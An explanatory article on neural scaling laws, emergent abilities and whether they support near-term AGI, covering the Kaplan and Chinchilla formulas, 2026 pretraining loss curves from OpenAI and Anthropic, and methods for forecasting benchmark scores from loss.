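# Scaling laws and emergent abilities as evidence for near-term AGI

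## The argument from scaling to near-term AGI

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a neural network's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it was trained on, or the computing power used to train it. An emergent ability is one that large language models have but smaller models of the same kind lack, and that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted. Since 2020, a number of researchers and essayists have combined the two to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at the level of a skilled person, is close. Critics mostly accept that models improve with scale, but dispute how much this implies about general intelligence.

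### How developers train and test a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The word "unhelpful" may be one token in one model and two ("un" and "helpful") in another. A neural network computes the probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

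Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed the network passages from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and at every position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). Training an ordinary network takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, so doubling both the parameters and the text quadruples the compute.

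Developers follow the training by watching the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next:

loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the next three tokens of a sentence. With logarithms to base 2, the penalties are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 raised to that power, or 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. If more training raises the three probabilities to 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, the loss falls to 1.33 bits and the perplexity to about 2.5. (Most papers use natural logarithms, which make the first loss 1.39.) The loss cannot reach zero, because the text so far never fully determines what people write next.

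A pretrained model continues text in the style of its sources, and it will imitate a confused writer as readily as an expert. Developers therefore train it further, and the most important method here is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a checker scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an essay written as a debate between a believer and a skeptic, the believer describes a model that completes a long proof once in a hundred tries. Rewarding those successes raises the rate to ten in a hundred and then to ninety, and the developers move on to longer proofs.

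Developers measure what the finished model can do by testing it on downstream tasks, meaning tasks other than predicting the next token. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a rule for scoring them. Loss is an average over every token in a text, whereas a benchmark score usually counts right answers, so a change in one may not come with a similar-sized change in the other.

### Five steps from compute to AGI

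In 2020 the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that simple neural networks will develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour as developers enlarge them and train them on more data, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data. In 2024 Aschenbrenner added growth rates to this idea in *Situational Awareness* and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

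1. More compute, with model size and data growing to match, lowers the loss by an amount that a scaling law predicts.
2. A model with a lower loss does better on downstream tasks.
3. The improvement includes abilities that nobody trained for, some of them absent from smaller models.
4. Enough of these abilities add up to general competence.
5. Compute, and the efficiency with which developers use it, are growing fast enough to get there soon.

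A lower loss does not obviously imply understanding, and Branwen connects the two by describing what a model must learn to reduce its loss, measured in bits per character. A program that guesses at random among the 256 values of a byte needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur reduces this to about 5, and learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to occur together ("Jefferson" makes "Washington" likelier) brings the model below 3, and at around 2 its sentences begin to make sense. After that, what the model has to learn gets harder and reduces the loss by less. Always choosing "she" over "he" for a woman called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering that someone in a story is dead saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. People manage about 0.7 bits per character by Branwen's figures. The remaining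 gap between a fluent model and a person consists of causality, common sense and the motives of others, so a model that closed it would have had to learn these.

Proponents expect scaling to produce general abilities because text touches on nearly everything people think about, so predicting it perfectly would require a large share of human abilities. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, calls language an "AGI-complete" task for this reason.

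The weak point in this reasoning is its reliance on average loss. The skeptic in Patel's debate remarks that models already beat people at predicting the next token. If so, matching the human figure is not enough for AGI. A model can achieve a lower average loss than a person by knowing more names, facts and turns of phrase, and still do worse on the few tokens that depend on reasoning. The loss alone does not show where an improvement came from.

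Branwen found the thesis logically impeccable, but he had doubts too. He suspected that the necessary text might not exist, or that models might keep absorbing facts without ever reaching the harder material. GPT-3 changed his mind because it picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt (in-context learning), though nobody had designed it to. His confidence thus rested more on step 3 than on the theory. In a dialogue he wrote with himself, he said he did not know what abilities the next fall in loss would bring.

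The blogger nost (2021) addressed this gap in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He granted that the loss would keep falling, that it might reach the limit set by the true randomness of text, and that a model at that point would have most human abilities. None of this establishes how quickly abilities improve with compute. The projections matter if ten times the compute makes a model noticeably smarter, but not if that takes a hundred successive factors of ten. The abilities people care about might even come only with a final reduction in loss too small to measure. Enthusiasts, he observed, point out that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2, but he was not convinced that it was in the relevant sense. He posted the piece as an unfinished draft and by then no longer stood by all of it, but he was right that the argument from perfect prediction gives no timetable, and that only measurements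 of how abilities have grown with scale can supply one.

Step 5 adds the timetable. Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2, and that better algorithms contribute about the same. Multiplied, they amount to a tenfold increase every year. He also adds "unhobbling", his term for changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work. He expects the total to produce, by 2027, another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likens to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. This comparison translates orders of magnitude, which can be measured, into school years, which can't, and the translation assumes steps 2, 3 and 4.

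Data could also run short before compute does. Patel's skeptic estimates that a model reliable enough to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more text than seems to exist. The believer replies that models can generate their own training material, much as they do in the reinforcement-learning loop above.

### Three meanings of "shallow"

People disagree about emergence partly because they define it differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) uses the usual definition, from Jason Wei and colleagues, under which an ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolation would not have predicted it. Many people use the term more loosely, for anything a model learns in pretraining without anyone aiming for it. An ability can be emergent in this loose sense and still develop gradually. Step 3 requires only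 the loose sense, although it is more dramatic if abilities appear suddenly.

Critics who call emergence shallow may mean that the jump comes from the metric. If a test gives credit only for completely correct answers, scores can stay near zero for a long time and then rise steeply, even though the model is improving steadily. The jumps in step 3 would then no longer be surprising, or give reason to hope (or fear) that the next larger model will have some unsuspected ability. But the larger model would still be able to do the task, and step 2 would be stronger, since steady progress is easier to forecast than leaps. Someone who expects AGI soon can therefore accept this criticism without weakening their argument much.

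A more damaging objection is that the model is only making better use of abilities it already had. nost argued that enlarging a model mostly "de-noises" capabilities that small models already show, making them more reliable and easier to elicit. Patel's skeptic makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, saying that it brings out latent capabilities and that, as of 2023, nobody had shown that it adds new ones. This objection weakens the claim of novelty in step 3 and therefore step 4. If training beyond some point only brings out capabilities that pretraining established early, scores should level off as fewer of them remain to be brought out. How much this matters depends on how extensive those capabilities are. An employer who gets reliable work from a model has no reason to care whether a smaller one could occasionally have done the same work.

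The remaining sense is pattern-matching, in which the model answers by similarity to its training examples and has no procedure that would work on new cases. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces a version of this idea to the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued that benchmarks measure skill and that enough training data can produce skill without any general reasoning. Patel's skeptic gives an example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, which asks who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. If most gains were of this kind, step 2 would still hold formally, since scores would rise as the loss fell, but step 4 would fail because the performance would not carry over to problems unlike the training text. Berti and colleagues doubt that performance curves can settle the question. They want evidence of a compact mechanism inside the network that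 explains the ability, and evidence that altering this mechanism changes the ability.

These charges are independent. A sudden rise in a model's accuracy at addition might disappear under a more lenient scoring rule even though the model had learned how to add, and a real jump in exam scores could come from memorised answers.

### What would count as AGI

Step 4 ends with the term "AGI", which has no settled meaning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term's first use to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, coined the term independently in 2001. Current definitions differ in what a system must do to qualify, so the relevant evidence depends on the definition.

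OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, the best evidence is work that a system completes over days or weeks with little supervision. Exam scores are indirect evidence, and a model's loss is even less direct. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI.

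Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and state that they are not measuring economic value. They take ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence and give each a tenth of the total score. Storing new memories therefore counts as much as mathematics, and a model that proves famous theorems but remembers nothing overnight cannot reach 100%. Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, and compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They judge what the system accomplishes rather than how, so they count pattern-matching against it only if it fails on unfamiliar tasks. To check this, they want tests that developers have never seen.

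ARC Prize, the organisation behind a series of reasoning tests, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, success after training on much of the internet is weaker evidence of AGI, because no person needs that much data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model came close to a perfect score in one of two test set-ups and used fewer actions than the typical human player. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI, because the test consists of small, closed worlds with fixed rules.

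AGI may therefore be years away or already here, depending on how it is defined. According to Musser, Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Also in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted test for judging their claims.

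## How loss falls with compute

The link between compute and loss is the best-measured part of the argument. Researchers have trained hundreds of models of different sizes and found that loss falls along smooth curves over many orders of magnitude of compute. Each further reduction takes far more compute than the one before.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They varied one quantity at a time and kept the others large enough not to hold the model back. In each case the loss L followed a power law:

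- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for a model with N parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for a training set of D tokens
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 for compute C, divided in the best way between model size and text

The last formula gives compute in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always lowers the loss by the same percentage, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Because the exponents here are small, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

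Taken literally, these formulas imply that the loss approaches zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew cannot happen. They calculated that their laws for compute and data start to contradict each other at a model of roughly a trillion parameters, with a loss of about 1.7 (in natural logarithms, as in the rest of this section). They suggested that such a model might have learned nearly everything predictable in the text, but warned that their estimate of its size could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

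The laws also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 fit this pattern, with 175 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

Two years later a group at DeepMind overturned the recipe. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula with three terms:

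L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor of the text would have. A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, while a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

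Since the two exponents are similar, model size and text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor Gopher had used about the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger network lowers the size penalty by 0.03, but its smaller training set raises the data penalty by 0.09. Chinchilla also did better on downstream tasks, scoring 67.5% on MMLU against Gopher's 60%.

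Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older recipe and traced its disagreement with Chinchilla to how the small training runs were done. The earlier work had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, warmed up the small models for too long, and not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. After correcting these problems, they obtained Chinchilla's proportions. Choices that look harmless in a small experiment can therefore cause errors when its results are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

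Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from a chart in the original Chinchilla paper and found that the formula, with its published constants, did not fit them well. The published error margins were also implausibly narrow, since justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their refit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. At Chinchilla's compute, the original constants imply that over 90 tokens per parameter is optimal, far from the 20 that DeepMind used, while the refit implies about 18.

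### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose a developer multiplies Chinchilla's compute by ten and splits the increase evenly, so that parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.2. The size penalty falls from 0.083 to 0.056 and the data penalty from 0.163 to 0.118, which brings the loss down from 1.94 to 1.86. Repeating the step gives:

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, original constants | Loss, refit |
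|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| × 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| × 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| × 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.78 | 1.86 |

With the original constants, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss that more compute could still remove by a little under 30%. The absolute reduction shrinks from 0.07 to 0.05 and then 0.04. The refit has a higher minimum loss, so more compute can reduce the loss by less.

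The first tenfold increase in compute raises the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next token from 14.4% to 15.5%. A perfect predictor would reach 18.5%. These figures don't measure what the improvement lets the model do, and the loss curve can stay smooth even if the model improves abruptly on a few tokens.

Even when compute grows at a steady exponential rate, the decline in loss slows over time. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, or tenfold every two years. If everything else stayed the same, the loss would fall by 0.07 in the first two years, 0.05 in the next two and 0.04 in the two after that.

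Forecasts of loss can be very accurate when the training recipe is fixed. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to correctly predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code.

### Loss at the frontier since 2022

The leading AI companies long kept most of their loss figures secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of text, and that most other methods harness that intelligence. He therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use perplexity in shared safety standards.

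The chart shows the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of 13 base models since GPT-3.5. Base models have gone through pretraining but not the later stages. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The company had already used this kind of test for GPT-4.5. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the developers preferred private code because public test questions often appear in training data, so models can answer them from memory.

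Two days later METR, an independent AI evaluator, fitted two straight lines to the chart. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years and a few months before February 2026 and by about 0.12 in the nine months after. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit excludes an unreleased internal model with an even lower loss.

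Loss fell unevenly across the models behind the two lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell a long way by GPT-6.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the 2026 decline therefore only returned OpenAI's models to a level they had reached a year earlier.

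Anthropic followed on 4 December, releasing its own pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

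The loss levels on the two charts are not comparable, because the companies tested their models on different texts. Some text is easier to predict, and a model may have a lower loss on repetitive code than on a novel even if it is equally capable with both. Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 600 bits on the same passage, but one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 240. Their losses are 2 and 2.5 bits per token, although they predict the passage equally well.

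Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer vocabulary is about twice as large and its tokens tend to be longer, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the chart would understate the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration.

### Why a curve against dates is not a scaling law

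A scaling law describes how loss changes with compute when the training method, data mix and test text stay fixed. The OpenAI and Anthropic charts have release dates on the horizontal axis. Between two releases, a company may have used more compute, found a more efficient method, collected better text or chosen a different model size, and each of these changes the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's data but said he would love to see the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

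The choice of model size alone can affect loss as much as a large change in compute. Small models cost less to run, so developers often train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends if they expect millions of people to use it. By the refitted constants, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens, which takes the same compute as Chinchilla, would have a loss about 0.06 higher. Removing that difference by adding compute would take roughly a tenfold increase. If a company went back from small models to large ones, a chart of its models' loss by date would therefore show a sudden improvement, even if the company had learned nothing new about training.

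Better methods and data also have a large effect. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on the whole internet, filtered by a program trained to pick out text that improves a model.

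Better data cut the compute a model needed for the same performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, the combined reduction is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the 3.2-fold a year that Aschenbrenner attributes to better algorithms, although his figure concerns the largest models.

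The experiment used less than a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and Patel and Han doubt that the proportions hold at larger scales. A small model has little capacity and gains a lot from careful data selection, while a large one can learn from mediocre text and may perform worse if strict filtering means it must train on the same passages dozens of times. Many improvements to training recipes also mainly prevented very large runs from failing, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit.

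They scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because they thought comparing losses on one fixed text would be unfair to models trained on different data. OpenAI's chart compares losses in that way, and the company's training data has very probably changed a good deal since GPT-3.5.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

If steady growth in compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly, a decline that speeds up needs another explanation. One may be that AI systems now do much of the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that additional AI labour has already made research there about twice as fast. This would not be enough to explain OpenAI's chart. On Aschenbrenner's estimate, better algorithms contribute about half of the yearly growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency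 of its use), so doubling the speed of research would raise that growth by only about half, whereas METR's estimates for the loss start at a factor of four. If AI spread gradually through the research process, the curve should also bend gradually, although thirteen points are too few to distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, that delayed research and spare compute arrived together. gw regards it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, when METR's curve bends, Greg Brockman described a model called Spud as the result of two years of research. gw estimates that another five or six months separate Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so this leaves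 time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size on computers that had been spare until there was a working method. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

This account explains why the loss was nearly flat for years and then fell steeply within months. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* likewise attributes the model to years of research, including research on pretraining, though a product launch is weak evidence. METR's two slopes average a little under 0.05 a year over the whole four years, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. If the 2026 decline comes mostly from clearing a backlog, the loss should soon return to falling at roughly that average rate. If AI-driven research is the main cause, the steep decline should continue. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's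 loss also seems to have fallen faster, so part of the acceleration may have a cause common to both companies.

Larger training runs are part of gw's explanation, but they are probably not enough without better methods. Using the original Chinchilla constants, reducing loss by 0.12 from Chinchilla's level takes about a hundred times the compute. This is only a rough guide, because loss on OpenAI's code may follow a different curve from loss on DeepMind's text, but a hundredfold increase within nine months would far exceed the usual growth rate. Still, the match between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 shows how much of the chart's shape could come from model size.

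The acceleration could also be specific to the test text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, as Mowshowitz reports. Ord also objects that newer models train more heavily on code, which would help them on a test made of code without making them better at predicting text in general.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides evidence on this objection from 19 reasoning models with public parameters. He measured the loss of their base models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data, and corrected for differences in how the models split text. Models with a low loss on one kind of text also had a low loss on the others, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects code alone. One company could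 still have made extra progress on code, because the correlation could be strong across models of very different sizes even if it had. Anthropic's curve comes from different text, which is further evidence that the result is not purely an artefact.

General measures of capability did not accelerate at the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, shows no break in early 2026, and neither does METR's own index, according to Techkoll. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, and that improvements in this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes.

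### Had pretraining stalled?

Before OpenAI published its data, many observers thought the gains from pretraining had largely run out. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, called 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining scaling. OpenAI had increased the amount of pretraining a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and much of the progress came from doing roughly the same thing at larger scales. Attention had since shifted to reinforcement learning.

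The view that pretraining had plateaued was right about OpenAI's main models, whose loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. But the fall in loss in 2026 showed that pretraining had not reached a limit, and GPT-4.5 had already achieved a lower loss in early 2025 by being larger. Raschka, who argued in 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", sees the new data as confirmation.

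The shortage of text that Patel's skeptic warned of could still be a real limit. In the Chinchilla formula, making a model larger reduces the size penalty but not the data penalty, which falls only if the model sees more text. Patel and Han found that better data accounted for most of the efficiency gains in their small models, but filtering a fixed collection of text can improve it only to a point. Companies now widely use synthetic data, which is text written by models, but Patel and Han did not test how well it substitutes for human text. They have no particular reason to think it fails, but if its benefits are limited, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

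## Predicting task scores from loss

A forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. To forecast a benchmark score, researchers usually predict a larger model's loss from its training compute, then convert that loss into a score with a curve fitted to smaller models. Several such forecasts have been accurate, mostly on tasks where the smaller models were already improving.

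### The two-stage method

The loss in these forecasts is often a task loss, which covers only the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, has an item about a woman trying to bathe a dog, with four possible endings. The task loss is the model's penalty for the right ending ("gets the dog wet, then it runs away again"), divided by the ending's length. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found that a formula of the Chinchilla type describes task losses well. For the second stage they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, as most others do:

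score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is roughly the score from guessing, and a + b is the highest score a model can reach. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and a + b, and k sets how steep the curve is there. A model scores about b when its loss is high, and its score rises towards a + b as the loss falls.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the loss has a floor of 0.5, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the part above the floor. The test offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. A developer has trained models with 1 and 100 units of compute and wants to know how a model with 10,000 units will do. Two sigmoids fit the small models:

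| Compute | Loss | Score if L₀ = 0.75 and k = 20 | Score if L₀ = 0.60 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.30 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 units | 0.90 | 29% | 29% |
| 10,000 units | 0.70 | 80% | 45% |

With the first sigmoid, the developer forecasts a score of 80% at a loss of 0.70. If the large model's loss turns out to be 0.75, it will score only 62.5%, so an error of 0.05 in the loss causes an error of about 17 points in the score. At a loss of 1.30, where the curve is flat, the same error would change the score by less than a hundredth of a point.

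The choice of sigmoid matters even more. Both curves fit the small models' scores, but their predictions for the large model differ by 35 points. Scores close to guessing tell us almost nothing about where the steep part of the curve begins, so training more small models helps only if some of their scores have begun to rise.

### Forecasts that worked

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss had a companion that predicted how well the model would program. OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast went straight from compute to the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

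−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Because of the logarithm, raising the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as raising it on an easy problem from 10% to 100%, so progress is measurable long before a model solves the hard problem reliably.

OpenAI registered its forecasts before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It called the forecast very accurate for the third-easiest group, which it charted, and almost as accurate for the others, with the main exception of the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected. OpenAI published no error in percentage points. The method required every small model to solve every problem at least once, given enough attempts. The result is therefore good evidence that developers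 can forecast how reliable an existing ability will become, but little evidence about abilities that small models lack.

Meta used the two-stage method for its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The largest of the small runs used 10²² FLOP, or 3,800 times less. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the finished model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize. Meta did not quantify the error either. When fitting the sigmoid, Meta included results from its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs and so covered more of the curve. This avoids the ambiguity in the invented example, but only a developer that already has larger models can do it, and it assumes that models trained on different data follow the same curve.

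Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted an average over many tasks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and related the loss L to the average share of questions a model gets wrong:

error = ε − c × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, c and γ are fitted. A fit to runs that took 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total predicted the average error of a model trained with 20 times as much compute to within one percentage point. Predicting the loss took less than a tenth as much compute as predicting the error, because loss becomes informative at much smaller model sizes than task scores do.

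Gadre and colleagues' average covered 17 of the 46 tasks they had tested. They kept a task only if at least one model with about 154 million parameters beat guessing on it by at least ten points, which removed the tasks where small models do no better than guessing. Averaging also lets errors on different tasks offset one another, and they acknowledged that individual tasks can be hard to predict.

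To predict scores on individual tasks, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training text for each size. They used these to forecast the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Training the ladder used about 1% of the compute of the two large models. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. Over all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. Forecasting scores directly from model size and data, without predicting loss first, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

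The largest misses were on ARC Challenge, where the ladder overestimated the loss and so underestimated the scores by about 17% of their value. Using the loss on general web text instead of the task loss cut this error to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model but made the HellaSwag forecasts worse, so a forecaster would have to know beforehand which loss suits which task. Forecast errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated more late in training (a correlation of 0.82), which gives forecasters some warning.

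The question format also affected what Bhagia and colleagues could predict. They had the models rank the full text of each answer. Asking for a letter from A to D is more common, but models can't reliably pick the right letter until they have several billion parameters, so every model in the ladder would have scored near chance.

### Tasks without a predictable curve

Gadre and colleagues had published their data for all 46 tasks, including those they left out of the average. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted each task's score against the loss and found six kinds of curve:

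- **Predictable:** the score improves smoothly and forms a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss.
- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the loss falls.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction, for example rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** the score improves overall but scatters widely.
- **Trendless:** the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then rises steeply, as on a sigmoid.

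Only 18 of the 46 well-known tasks (39%) followed a regular, predictable curve. This figure depends on the models, none of which had more than 6.9 billion parameters. A trendless task may be too hard for all of them, and a sigmoid can describe a breakthrough task once some models have reached the steep part of the curve. But this doesn't help a forecaster who has only the small models.

The text used to measure loss can also change which model looks better. The 46-task data include models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, and models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that also contains program code. Lourie and colleagues compared the two groups on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models scored better at the same loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored better when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag,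 the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models again looked much better when it was measured on code.

Training on code probably explains much of this. A model trained on code predicts code well even if its English is mediocre, so a model trained on C4 with the same loss on code has to be stronger in other respects. The same problem could affect OpenAI's 2026 chart, which also measures loss on code.

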